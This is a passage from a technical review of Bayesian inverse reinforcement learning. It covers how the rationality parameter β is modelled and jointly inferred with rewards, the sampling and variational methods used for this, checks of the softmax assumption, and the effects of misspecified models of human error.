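The remaining proposition states that if the person always chooses optimally, the true reward function maximises the likelihood whatever β the observer assumes. It is meant to show that a low β is harmless with a perfect demonstrator. The proof leaves out the normaliser, and the claim is false once it is included. Suppose the commuter always takes the river path, and her true rewards are 1 for that path and 0 for the other, a vector of length one. Rewards of 0.71 and −0.71 also have length one, but at β = 1 they give the river path a probability of 0.80, against 0.73 for the true rewards. With two options, an optimal choice is still more probable under the true preference than under the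 opposite one at any positive β. This weaker result is enough to explain why underestimating β often leaves the recommended action unchanged.

A low β isn't safe for every purpose. When Ghosal and colleagues measured error in the inferred rewards instead of regret, underestimating β did make the results worse. A modeller can therefore lean towards low values if they only need a good policy, but not if they want to know how much the commuter would pay to avoid the main road.

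### One β or many

All these priors assume that each person has a single inverse temperature, β. Bui and colleagues relaxed this assumption by giving each state its own weight. Two papers from 2026 divide β in other ways.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature of the reward its own β. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright on every attempt but pay no attention to how close it passes to a laptop, although she cares about both. If φᵢ is the total of feature i along a trajectory and θᵢ is its weight in the reward, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

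exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

When βᵢ is near zero, its feature has almost no effect on the formula, so we can't tell from the demonstrations whether she is indifferent to the laptop or forgot about it.

If the model has a single β, behaviour determines the ratios between the reward weights but not their overall scale. Giving each feature its own β leaves the ratios undetermined too. Suppose a commuter's choices imply that β times the reward weight is 2 for travel time and 0.5 for noise. She may care four times as much about time as about noise, or she may care equally about both and be four times as responsive to time when she chooses. Only the priors or new evidence can distinguish these explanations.

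Merker and colleagues' method looks for features that vary more than expected between demonstrations, since features that a person controls carefully should vary little. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations. When fitting the rewards, the method gives the named feature a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features. The researchers tuned the two values on simulated data. In simulations with a robot arm, this method recovered the rewards faster than asking about randomly chosen features.

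They also tested the idea on 12 people with a real arm. After the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 with no guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot's own attempt. Most of the benefit seems to come from the separate βs. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used them, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation does make the separate βs easier to defend, since it gives the observer a reason to believe the person was attending to that feature. The robot always named the right feature in the study, so this part of the result doesn't test how well the method finds it.

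Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one comparison to the next in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a reward model fitted to their choices then guides further training. People tend to make a known error on some questions. For example, when told about an outspoken philosophy graduate called Linda, most people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

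A second language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects such a bias, and the comparison gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

They tested this on questions written to provoke cognitive biases, with simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a model trained with the varying β answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. Models trained with a fixed β from 0.1 to 1, or with a β chosen at random for each comparison, answered correctly about 1.7% of the time.

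The fixed values fail because if three of four judgements on a question favour the wrong answer, the fitted reward will favour it too at any positive β. Varying β reverses this only if the biased judgements get less than a third of the β of the sound one. The improvement therefore comes from the second model's ability to recognise biased answers. For the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the gain over a fixed β was more than 80 percentage points. For the four on which it did little better than guessing, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the model's judgements on types where they pointed the wrong way.

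Because this β depends on which answer the person chose, it is no longer the parameter of a softmax. Suppose the sound answer has a reward higher by 1, and β is 0.98 if the person chooses it and 0.02 if she chooses the biased one. The softmax formula then gives the two answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.50, which add up to more than one. Horter and colleagues in effect have a rule for giving suspicious data less weight in training. It may be a good rule, but putting this β into the likelihood doesn't produce a posterior over rewards. For that, β would have to depend on the question or the person, and be fixed before the answer is known.

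## Computing the joint posterior over rewards and temperature

Once the modeller has a prior on β, Bayes' rule gives a joint posterior over rewards and β. For the commuter, deriving this posterior takes only a few lines of algebra. Most other problems need a program, and the commuter's exact posterior is a good test case for that program.

### The ten choices by hand

Take the ten choices again, eight of A and two of B, with R1 and R2 equally probable and a Gamma(1,1) prior on β. The value gap is 1, so the probability of taking the better route is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)). Solving for β gives β = ln(p / (1 − p)), and therefore

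e^(−β) = (1 − p) / p and dβ = dp / (p(1 − p))

The prior density times dβ is their product, dp / p². As β goes from 0 to infinity, p goes from 0.5 to 1. The two marginal likelihoods are therefore

L(R1) = ∫ p⁸(1 − p)² dp / p² = ∫ p⁶(1 − p)² dp = 0.00361

L(R2) = ∫ p²(1 − p)⁸ dp / p² = ∫ (1 − p)⁸ dp = 0.000217

with all the integrals running from 0.5 to 1. The odds for R1 are 16.6 to 1, compared with 403 to 1 when β is fixed at 1. The observer is now 94.3% sure that the commuter prefers the river path, instead of 99.8%.

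Most of the change comes from the evidence for R2, which rises about fifteenfold, from 0.0000146 to 0.000217, when we average over β. The evidence for R1 falls from 0.0059 to 0.0036. Values of β below 0.5, at which her preference has little effect on her choices, contribute 92% of the evidence for R2 but only 20% of the evidence for R1.

The averaged odds are the average of e^(6β), the odds at a fixed β, over the values of β that would be plausible if R2 were true:

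L(R1) / L(R2) = ∫ e^(6β) p(β | R2, D) dβ

If R2 is true, half of the posterior probability for β lies below 0.15, where e^(6β) is less than 2.5. Averaging over β can also strengthen a conclusion. It gives odds of 16.6 to 1, the same as a fixed β of 0.47, so an observer who had fixed β at 0.1 would become more confident by averaging.

### Drawing rewards and temperatures together

With dozens of unknown rewards, the integrals have no simple formula. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which produces a long chain of samples in which each pair of R and β eventually appears in proportion to its posterior probability. Their main sampler is a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Each round goes as follows:

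1. Draw a candidate pair of R and β from the prior, solve the decision process and form the softmax policy, as in the four steps given earlier.
2. Compute the probability of the observed actions under that policy.
3. Compare this with the probability under the current pair. Accept the candidate for certain if it is at least as high, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
4. After a rejection, record the current pair again.

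The simple acceptance rule follows from the choice of proposals. In general, Metropolis–Hastings accepts a move from x to x̃ with probability

min{ 1, [ f(x̃) / g(x̃ | x) ] / [ f(x) / g(x | x̃) ] }

where f is the density to sample from and g is the density of the proposals. Here x is a pair of R and β, and f is its posterior, which is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The proposals come from the prior whatever the current pair is, so g is the prior. Dividing f by g leaves the likelihood, and the unknown constant in the posterior cancels from the ratio.

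Suppose the chain for the commuter is at R1 with β = 1, where the ten choices have a probability of 0.0059. If the candidate is R2 with β = 0.1, the choices have a probability of 0.00071, so the chain accepts it 12% of the time. If the candidate is R2 with β = 1, the chain accepts it one time in 403. In a long run, 94.3% of the samples should have R1 as the reward function.

The algorithm in the paper's preprint also divides each pair's likelihood by the pair's prior density before comparing the two pairs. Taken literally, this removes the prior from the result, because pairs are already proposed in proportion to their prior density and the division cancels that weighting. With a uniform prior on rewards, the division does not affect the reward part, but it replaces the gamma prior on β with a flat one.

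For the commuter, the odds would become 50 to 1 instead of 16.6 to 1. If she had taken the river path on all ten mornings, a flat prior would give an improper posterior. The chain would get stuck at large values of β. With the reward held at R1 and β at 8, it would accept about one candidate in 500, compared with one in nine under the correct rule.

The text above the printed algorithm gives the correct ratio of posteriors, with the prior in it. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis most likely dropped the prior from the numerator when they wrote out the pseudocode, and their code may well have been correct. Anyone who implements the sampler should use the plain likelihood ratio and check the output against the 94.3% from the commuter example.

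Their second sampler also estimates the rewards that the agent received along the way. Each reward is 1 or 0, and the reward function gives the probability of a 1. The sampler uses Gibbs sampling, which alternates between two updates. Given a reward function, it draws a possible sequence of rewards for the observed steps. Given that sequence, it proposes a new reward function and a new β, and accepts or rejects them as before. The beta prior on the reward probabilities makes it easy to propose a new reward function, because updating the prior only requires counting ones and zeros.

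### What the samplers achieved in 2011

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested both samplers on two kinds of random environment. In the first, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the states, with some overlap. The second was a grid maze where a move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring square. They averaged results over 100 environments and drew 10,000 samples in each, with 2,000 steps to warm up the chain.

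Each method's score was the total value, summed over all states, that the greedy policy for its inferred rewards lost under the true rewards. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler clearly lost less value than the demonstrator in both environments, and it improved considerably with longer demonstrations. The Gibbs sampler was less consistent and fell between the Metropolis–Hastings sampler and the demonstrator. A game-theoretic method by Syed and Schapire stayed close to the demonstrator but never beat it. Ng and Russell's linear programming method was often much worse.

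Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suggest that the Gibbs sampler did worse because it also had to estimate the reward sequence. But the imaginary rewards don't affect the agent's actions, so averaging over them gives the same posterior on reward functions as the first model. If both chains had converged, they should have agreed. A more likely cause is that the Gibbs sampler moves slowly. If the agent took an action 48 times in some state, the imaginary rewards tie each proposed reward so closely to the previous one that, on average, it keeps 96% of the previous one's distance from one half.

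The demonstrators were softmax agents, so these results test the computation but not the assumption that demonstrators follow a softmax policy. The comparison also lacks a control policy that takes the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state. A softmax agent takes its best action most often, so with enough data this policy would avoid the demonstrator's mistakes without inferring any rewards. Inferring rewards should work better than this control in states that the demonstrator rarely visited, but the experiments don't separate this benefit from the benefit of acting greedily.

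### Climbing to the most probable pair

Choi and Kim look for the single most probable pair of R and β, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, instead of sampling the whole posterior. They chose the MAP estimate because the optimal policy for the reward averaged over the posterior can contradict the demonstrations, as it does in their five-state chain.

Besides the Gamma(1,1) prior on β, the model has a normal prior on each reward weight. The mean and precision of each normal distribution are unknown and have their own priors. Averaging over the mean and precision gives each weight a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom. This distribution has much heavier tails than a normal distribution, so a few rewards can be large without greatly lowering the reward function's prior probability.

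The method starts from a guess and moves repeatedly in the direction that raises the log posterior fastest. For β, the slope is

Σ_t [ Q*(s_t, a_t) − Σ_b π(b | s_t) Q*(s_t, b) ] − 1

The bracket compares the value of the chosen action with the average value under the current policy. If the agent chose better than the policy predicts, the slope is positive and β rises. The −1 comes from the Gamma(1,1) prior. For the commuter under R1, the slope is 98 − 10 × (9 + p) − 1, which is zero at p = 0.7, or β = 0.85.

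The slope for a reward depends on how Q* changes when that reward changes. As long as the same policy stays optimal, Q* is a linear function of the rewards. Its derivative with respect to one reward is the expected discounted number of times the agent will collect that reward. If the commuter's reward for the river path rises by 0.1, Q*(A) rises by 1 and Q*(B) by 0.9, because taking the main road only delays her return to the river path by a day. Choi and Kim prove that Q* is convex in the rewards and has a derivative almost everywhere. At the kinks, where the optimal policy changes, they use the slope from one side. The posterior can have several peaks, so the method may stop at one that isn't the highest.

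A peak also gives no measure of confidence. For the commuter, the highest joint density under R1 is 2.3 times the highest under R2, although the odds for R1 are 16.6 to 1. The density under R2 is high only in a narrow range of β near zero, and the MAP estimate does not account for the width of that range. The peak also moves when the modeller changes variables. Under R1, the density over β peaks at β = 0.85, but the density over ln β peaks at the value corresponding to β = 1.26.

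### Grids with better and worse experts

Choi and Kim first tested the method on grids where an agent could move in four directions or stay put. Each action had a 30% chance of failing, in which case the agent moved at random. They divided the grid into two-by-two blocks, gave a random 30% of the blocks a reward from a standard normal distribution, and left the rest at zero. A 24×24 grid has 144 such blocks.

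The main measure was how much value the optimal policy for the inferred rewards lost under the true rewards. The experiments compared the hierarchical method with maximum-entropy IRL and with two versions of ordinary Bayesian IRL that fix β at 1. One version found the MAP rewards by hill climbing, and the other averaged rewards over 20,000 MCMC steps.

With optimal experts, the hierarchical method did significantly better than both fixed-β versions and about as well as maximum-entropy IRL. Choi and Kim attribute its advantage over the fixed-β versions partly to β, which rose far above 1 because the experts never made mistakes. But the hierarchical method also used a more flexible reward prior, and no experiment changed only the prior or only the treatment of β. The MAP version of ordinary Bayesian IRL beat the averaging version. Choi and Kim take this as evidence for the MAP, though unconverged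 MCMC could have produced the same result.

They then used two kinds of imperfect expert on the 24×24 grid, with 240 demonstrations of 48 steps each. Near-optimal experts chose at random among all actions whose Q* was within ε of the best. Short-horizon experts could plan only h steps ahead. Neither kind follows a softmax policy, which makes this a more demanding test than the 2011 test.

With near-optimal experts, the hierarchical method lost the least value at every ε. Ordinary Bayesian IRL with β = 1 had its smallest loss at a middle value of ε, where its assumed level of error roughly matched the experts', and did worse on either side. This comparison is the paper's clearest evidence for estimating β. When ε was large, all the methods found better policies than the experts' own.

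No method beat the short-horizon experts. The hierarchical method still did significantly better than ordinary Bayesian IRL, and about as well as maximum-entropy IRL. Choi and Kim explain that all the methods assume the same level of error over the whole future, while these experts are perfect up to step h and random afterwards. A β fitted to their behaviour can lower the observer's confidence, but it can't represent a failure to see distant rewards.

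The hierarchical method showed no clear advantage on a second measure, the share of the expert's optimal actions that the inferred policy got wrong. Choi and Kim prefer the first measure because it also reflects how bad each wrong action is. The hierarchical method may therefore have reduced the severity of mistakes more than their number.

### San Francisco taxis

Choi and Kim also applied the method to GPS records from San Francisco taxis. They selected 1,861 trips by 20 taxis, covering 4,335 miles, and matched them to a map with 20,518 road segments. Each segment was a state, and each action was a turn into another segment. The destination had a reward of zero and ended the trip. Every other segment had a negative reward that depended on its length, road type, speed limit and number of lanes, and on the angle of the turn. All the trips shared one set of reward weights and one β.

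The methods were compared by four-fold cross-validation on the trips, using the share of turns predicted correctly at intersections and the share of distance driven on correctly predicted segments. The hierarchical method was the most accurate, followed by ordinary Bayesian IRL. Both beat maximum-entropy IRL, the shortest route, and a simple reward based on how often drivers used each kind of road. The simple reward also beat maximum-entropy IRL, perhaps because there were few features and the road network has deterministic transitions.

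This is useful evidence that the approach can predict real choices, but much weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted, because nobody knows their true rewards. A shared β also treats a new driver and an expert as equally reliable.

Villin and Dimitrakakis use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which turns a gradient-based search into a sampler by adding random noise to each step. The gradient pulls the chain towards probable rewards, and the noise makes it visit less probable ones too. Proposals from the prior, by contrast, do not use what the chain has already found.

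### Putting the distribution on action values

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, describe the general recipe. The modeller picks a family of simple distributions and finds the member q with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. This is the same as maximising

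E_q[ log p(D | z) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

where z stands for the unknown quantities. The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The whole expression is never larger than the log of the marginal likelihood.

Bajgar and colleagues apply a version of this in Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), which puts the distribution on Q* instead of on the rewards. The rearranged Bellman equation given earlier converts Q* to rewards, so the method can compare the implied rewards with the reward prior without solving the planning problem required to compute Q* from rewards.

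A neural network gives each action value a mean, a variance and correlations with the others, and treats them all as jointly normal. Two steps then need approximations. The maximum of several normal variables isn't normal, so the method replaces it with a normal variable of roughly the same mean and variance. The softmax probability also has no simple formula when the action values are uncertain. For two actions whose gap has mean m and variance v, the approximation is

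P(A) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βm / √(1 + 3β²v / π²)))

With β = 1, m = 1 and v = 1, this gives 0.706, compared with 0.731 when the gap is known to be 1.

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with ValueWalk, an MCMC method that also works with action values, and with AVRIL, an earlier variational method from 2021. They used 100 random 8×8 grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps. For the returns below, they optimised a policy for the average inferred reward and scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 100.

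| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

AVRIL learns a distribution over rewards and a single estimate of Q*, with a weight that sets how strongly the two are constrained to agree. In a 3×3 grid, a weight of 0.5 reduced the standard deviation of the reward to almost zero in eight of nine states, while a weight of 0.1 left the posterior close to the prior. A very narrow posterior from a few demonstrations can therefore reflect the method rather than the evidence.

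QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, scoring close to a leading imitation method. But it doesn't infer β. In the main experiments, Bajgar and colleagues gave it the β used to generate the demonstrations (2 in the grids, 3 in a simulated lunar lander and 5 in a driving task). They leave estimating β to future work.

Experiments in grids tested the effect of assuming a wrong β by crossing four true levels with four assumed ones. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. With more demonstrations, the effect of the assumed β changed, but a slight underestimate still seemed safer than an overestimate. Ghosal and colleagues likewise advise erring on the low side.

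The printed objective also has a problem with large datasets. It averages the probability of each choice over q and then takes the logarithm, whereas the general recipe averages the logarithm. Suppose β = 1 and the commuter takes the river path on 80% of a very large number of mornings. A gap known to be 1.39 fits this record, but by the formula above, so does a gap with a mean of 2.06 and a standard deviation of 2. More mornings don't distinguish between them, so the result depends on the prior. With a normal prior centred on a gap of zero, the variance settles at 63% of its prior value instead of shrinking towards zero as it should.

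The grid experiments couldn't show this, because 25 observed steps across 64 states include few repeated visits. The objective can also exceed the log marginal likelihood, so a modeller can't safely run the method at several values of β and use the resulting objectives to weight those values.

### Where the computation fails

Importance sampling avoids Markov chains by drawing many pairs of R and β from the prior and weighting each pair by its likelihood. The usual check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each draw. It equals the number of draws if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. The method works well at the commuter's fork, where the effective sample size for the ten choices is about 43% of the number of draws.

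Now suppose she passes twenty forks, each with its own unknown preference. Only about one draw in a million gets all twenty preferences right. Among 10,000 draws, a few that get most of them right will take nearly all the weight, so the effective sample size falls close to 1 and repeated runs give different answers. For the same reason, a Metropolis–Hastings chain with proposals from the prior repeats one pair for long stretches. Proposals that change a few rewards at a time or follow the gradient usually help.

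Smaller steps cause a different problem, because behaviour determines the product of β and the rewards much more precisely than it determines either one. Suppose the commuter takes the river path on 800 of 1,000 mornings. The product βΔ is then 1.39 ± 0.08, an uncertainty of about 6%. Under the exponential priors used earlier, the plausible values of β still cover a sevenfold range. A sampler that changes β alone can move it only about 6% at a time before the fit gets noticeably worse, so crossing that range takes more than a thousand random steps.

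In a plot of the chain, β and the size of the rewards drift slowly in opposite directions while their product stays steady. Separate chains can give the same predictions but different values of β. The simplest remedy is to fix the unit of reward completely. Otherwise, the modeller can add a move that multiplies every reward by k and divides β by k, with k and 1/k equally probable. This move leaves the likelihood unchanged and multiplies Q* by k, so the program doesn't have to solve the decision process again. The sampler accepts the move with a probability equal to the ratio of the prior densities times k^(d−1), capped at 1, where d is the number of rewards.

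A variational method can miss this ridge altogether. Zhou and colleagues describe the common "mean-field" family, which treats all the unknowns as independent. If ln β and the log of the reward size have a correlation of −0.95 in a normal posterior, the best independent approximation gives each a standard deviation only 31% of the correct one, so the program reports β more precisely than the data justify.

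Dependence on the starting point is another warning sign, since a converged chain no longer depends on where it began. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis started their version of Ramachandran and Amir's method from Ng and Russell's solution because other starting points generally gave worse results. They also reported that the chain had converged, but if it had converged to the full posterior, the starting point would not have mattered. Slow sampling may therefore have contributed to the poor results that they blamed on the prior.

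The last problem is planning time. Drawing 10,000 samples in each of 100 environments required solving a decision process a million times for every setting tested. The taxi model needed fewer steps, but each trip had its own destination, so one gradient step could require about 1,400 solutions on a map of 20,518 segments.

Programs often stop planning early to save time, which can distort the likelihood without any error message. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* uses 100 passes of the Bellman equation each time it computes action values. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so after 100 passes 0.003% of it remains if γ is 0.9, but 37% if γ is 0.99. An error shared by all the actions in a state cancels in the softmax, but the rest changes the policy. Doubling the number of passes for a few samples shows whether the likelihood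 is still changing.

With a softmax over Q*, uncertainty about β needn't add much to this computation. Q* depends on the rewards and not on β, so the program can solve the decision process once for each candidate R and then evaluate the likelihood at, say, fifty values of β. A weighted sum of these likelihoods gives L(R), as the integrals did for the commuter, so the sampler only has to explore the rewards. Soft action values depend on β, so the program would have to solve the decision process separately for each of the fifty values.

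## Checking the fitted model against behaviour it cannot produce

A correctly computed posterior can still give the wrong rewards, because the computation assumes that the agent follows a softmax policy. The four tests below, ordered from quickest to most demanding, can show whether the behaviour supports that assumption.

The tests reveal little if the rewards are too flexible. With a separate reward for every state-action pair, a softmax can fit almost any policy perfectly, as in the tired commuter example. The modeller should therefore run the tests with known rewards, with rewards built from a few features, or on states left out of the fit.

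### Log-odds against value gaps

For two actions, the softmax makes the log-odds of choosing the better one equal to β × Δ, where Δ is the gap between their values. One can test this by grouping choices with similar gaps and plotting log(a/b) against the gap for each group, where a and b are the number of times the agent took the better and worse action. The points should lie on a line through the origin with slope β. The gaps must come from the same action values as the likelihood, whether those are Q* or soft action values.

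Each point has a standard error of about √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the number of times each option was chosen. The commuter's eight-and-two record gives log-odds of 1.39 with a standard error of 0.79, so a wide range of lines would fit. With 80 and 20 choices, the standard error falls to 0.25.

The table gives the log-odds for a softmax agent with β = 1 and for three agents that depart from it.

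| Agent | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Habit of taking the worse action nine times in ten | −1.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Chooses at random on one occasion in ten | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Normal shocks of the same spread | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

A habit lowers the whole log-odds line without changing its slope, because the default policy in the information-cost model multiplies the odds by a constant, here one ninth. Occasional inattention flattens the line, and the log-odds never exceed 2.9 however large the gap. Normal shocks bend the line upwards, but the bend is hard to see until the gaps are large.

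A missing reward can shift the line the same way a habit does. If the commuter likes a bakery on the main road and the model leaves the bakery out, she will seem to have a habit of going that way. Closing the river path for a few weeks could help separate the two explanations. A habit of taking the main road should grow stronger, but there is no particular reason to expect her liking for the bakery to change.

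Duplicated options produce a second line parallel to the first. If the river path splits into two paths, one on each bank, and the commuter treats them as one route, the log-odds of choosing the main road over either path rise by ln 2, or about 0.69.

### Fitting β to parts of the data

The next test keeps the rewards fixed and fits a separate β to each part of the data. Suppose the commuter takes the better route on 60 of her first 100 mornings and 80 of the next 100. With a value gap of 1, the fitted β is 0.41 for the first half and 1.39 for the second, while a single β fitted to all 200 mornings is 0.85. Twice the difference in log likelihood between the two fits is 9.7. If β had stayed the same, a value that large would occur in about one in 500 records. With the same percentages but only ten mornings in each half, the value would be 0.97, which is common when β is constant.

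A β that rises over time suggests that the agent was still learning. The modeller can also compare easy states with hard ones, and the definition of "hard" determines what the comparison can reveal:

- If β is high for rewards a few steps away and close to zero for distant ones, the agent probably has a short planning horizon. Choi and Kim's short-horizon experts would show this pattern.
- If β is steady where the outcome of an action is certain but changes where it is uncertain, the agent may have false beliefs about the environment.

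In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) model one such false belief, the illusion of control, by raising every transition probability to a power n and rescaling. With n = 2, an agent treats a 70% chance of success as 84%, so it takes risky actions too often, even if it is careful everywhere else.

A modeller who tries twenty ways of splitting the data should expect about one to look significant at the 5% level by chance, so it is better to choose the splits before looking at the results.

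### Simulating from the posterior

An agent can pass both of these tests and still behave in a way that a softmax agent almost never would. Simulation can reveal this:

1. Draw a reward function and a β from the posterior.
2. Simulate as many choices as the real agent made, from the same starting states.
3. Compute some feature of the simulated behaviour that the fit did not use directly.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and see whether the real agent falls within the simulated range.

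The choice of feature matters because fitting the model already makes it match some features of the data. If the commuter takes the river path on 80 of 100 mornings, the simulated commuters will take it about as often, so comparing those frequencies tests very little.

The number of times she switches routes is more useful. Under a softmax, every order of 80 river-path trips and 20 main-road trips is equally probable, whatever the rewards and β. The average number of switches is 32, with a standard deviation of 3.2. A commuter who tends to repeat yesterday's route might switch only ten times, seven standard deviations below the average. Her 100 choices then contain much less evidence than 100 independent ones, so the posterior is too narrow.

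### Predicting choices the model has not seen

The last test is to fit the model to part of the data and predict the rest. Holding out whole forks, or choices made after a change such as a new toll, tests whether the rewards carry over to new situations, while holding out random mornings at a familiar fork only tests whether the model can reproduce the choice frequencies there.

Log loss is a better score here than the share of correct predictions because it penalises misplaced confidence. If the commuter takes the river path 80% of the time, a model with a gap of 1 predicts her route correctly on 80% of mornings whether β is 1.39 or 5. The average log loss is 0.50 with β = 1.39 and 1.01 with β = 5. Giving each route a probability of 0.5 yields a log loss of 0.69, so the model with β = 5 scores worse than a coin toss.

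Cundy and Filan used prediction to test whether people plan with familiar sub-routes. In their simulated example, a taxi driver who knows the way to work goes there first and then on to a nearby destination, even when a direct route is shorter. In a standard softmax model, the driver chooses one step at a time, so the fitted model tends to account for the detour with rewards along the way. Cundy and Filan's model applies the softmax to whole sub-routes as well as single steps.

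They tried both models on Wikispeedia, a game in which people click through Wikipedia links to reach a target article. The model with sub-routes predicted the players' targets much more accurately. This is good evidence against the step-by-step softmax as a model of human navigation, because the game sets the target, so the correct answer is known.

### A demonstrator who is teaching

People who know that someone is learning from them may take a less direct route to make their goal clearer. In *Showing versus Doing*, a teacher who knows the reward function R chooses trajectory j with probability proportional to

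P(R | j)^α

where P(R | j) is the probability that an observer would give to R after seeing j, assuming an ordinary softmax demonstrator. A larger α makes the teacher concentrate more on the most informative trajectories.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. Half only had to reach the goal, while the others had to show a partner where it was. For each of two goals, the researchers counted how many of three trials followed the path that best distinguished it from the other goals. The average was 1.82 for people showing a partner the goal and 1.05 for people who only had to reach it.

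In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid where some colours of tile were safe and others lost them points. Those who were showing which tiles were safe revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other participants. They often looped between safe tiles to show that these were harmless. They didn't earn noticeably fewer points, but under a model that discounts future rewards, each loop is a delay and therefore a mistake.

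For four of the eight reward functions, the fitted β was between 25 and 50 when people were doing the task, but between 3 and 13 when they were showing it. For the other four, it was 50 in both conditions. Even though β could be lowered, the softmax fitted the showing behaviour less well than the teaching model did. The simulation test would reveal this misfit if the modeller counted repeat visits.

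A model that fits behaviour poorly can still recover the rewards well. A standard IRL algorithm that did not model teaching recovered the true rewards better from people who were showing someone else how to do a task than from people who were just doing it. The people who were teaching took detours that ruled out other reward functions, and this improved the estimates more than the incorrect model of behaviour worsened them.

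### Why a repeated mistake is worse than a random one

Random slips tend to average out. If the commuter takes her preferred route 60% of the time, ten mornings might mislead an observer, but a thousand almost certainly won't. If she keeps making the same mistake, though, more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

Suppose she prefers the river path but wrongly believes that it is usually flooded, so she takes the main road nine mornings in ten. To explain this, a softmax model must either keep her true rewards and set β to zero, because any positive β would make the river path more likely, or reverse her rewards and set β to 2.20. With the best β for each explanation, the likelihood ratio in favour of the reversed rewards is 40 to 1 after ten mornings and about 10¹⁶ to 1 after a hundred.

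A shared β also spreads the damage to other choices. Suppose she makes 100 choices at each of her two forks, where the true gaps are 1 in the morning and 2 in the evening. She is right 90 times in the morning but, because of a false belief about the evening route, only 10 times in the evening. Under her true rewards, the slope of the log likelihood at β = 0 is

1 × (90 − 50) + 2 × (10 − 50) = −40

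The slope is negative and keeps falling as β rises, so the best-fitting β is zero. The model then treats her careful morning choices as uniformly random too.

### Mistaking a short horizon for a preference

Chan and colleagues studied this problem by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. One of their simulated agents is myopic and plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. In a small grid, it heads for a nearby reward because the larger one is beyond its horizon. A softmax model includes both rewards in the agent's planning, so the inferred value of the nearby reward can't be much smaller than that of the distant one.

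The size of the error is easy to calculate for a single decision. Suppose the nearby reward is worth 1 and the distant one 4, with no discounting, and the agent can see only the nearby one and goes there. Each reward can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 25 possible reward functions, all equally probable at the start. The log loss here is the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward function, so it starts at ln 25, or 3.22.

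| How the observer models the agent | Log loss after one choice | After ten identical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct horizon | 3.11 | 3.00 |
| Softmax, exponential prior of rate 1 on β | 4.33 | 10.8 |
| Softmax, β fixed at 10 | 32.5 | about 300 |

The observer who knows the horizon learns that the nearby reward is probably above zero, which is all the behaviour reveals. Both softmax observers do worse than if they had ignored the behaviour. A prior on β makes the damage much smaller, but the damage still grows with more data.

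Chan and colleagues compared two observers on 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. One observer knew the agent's exact irrationality, and the other assumed a softmax with β = 10. Assuming a softmax could raise the log loss above 4.16, which is the loss from keeping a uniform prior over the 64 reward functions. The increase in loss was also far greater than the differences between irrationalities when the observer had the correct model. They also found that assuming the wrong model did large harm in a simulated driving task.

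Fixing β at 10 makes this a harsh test. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β recovers some of the loss for myopic agents, so a modeller who puts a prior on β should do better than the softmax observer here.

With the correct model, irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour. In the driving task, a car merged into another lane, and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to speed. Before the observer saw the driver's behaviour, the log loss was 1.39. When the observer knew the driver's planning horizon, seeing the behaviour reduced the loss to 0.69 for a horizon of three steps, 0.82 for five and 1.38 for seven. Drivers with the longest horizon merged in much the same way whatever their preference, so the observer learned almost nothing about it from their behaviour. Some of the short-sighted drivers who cared most about speed left the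 road to overtake.

In many cases, an observer who knew the type of irrationality but not its degree still did better than one who assumed a softmax. An observer who confused two types of myopia, a fixed horizon and heavy discounting, also did better. It is therefore worth finding out roughly what kind of mistake an agent makes, even if the modeller can't measure it precisely.

### How much a small modelling error matters

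These were large errors in the model. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred rewards. They proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one for an observer who estimates the reward parameters by maximum likelihood.

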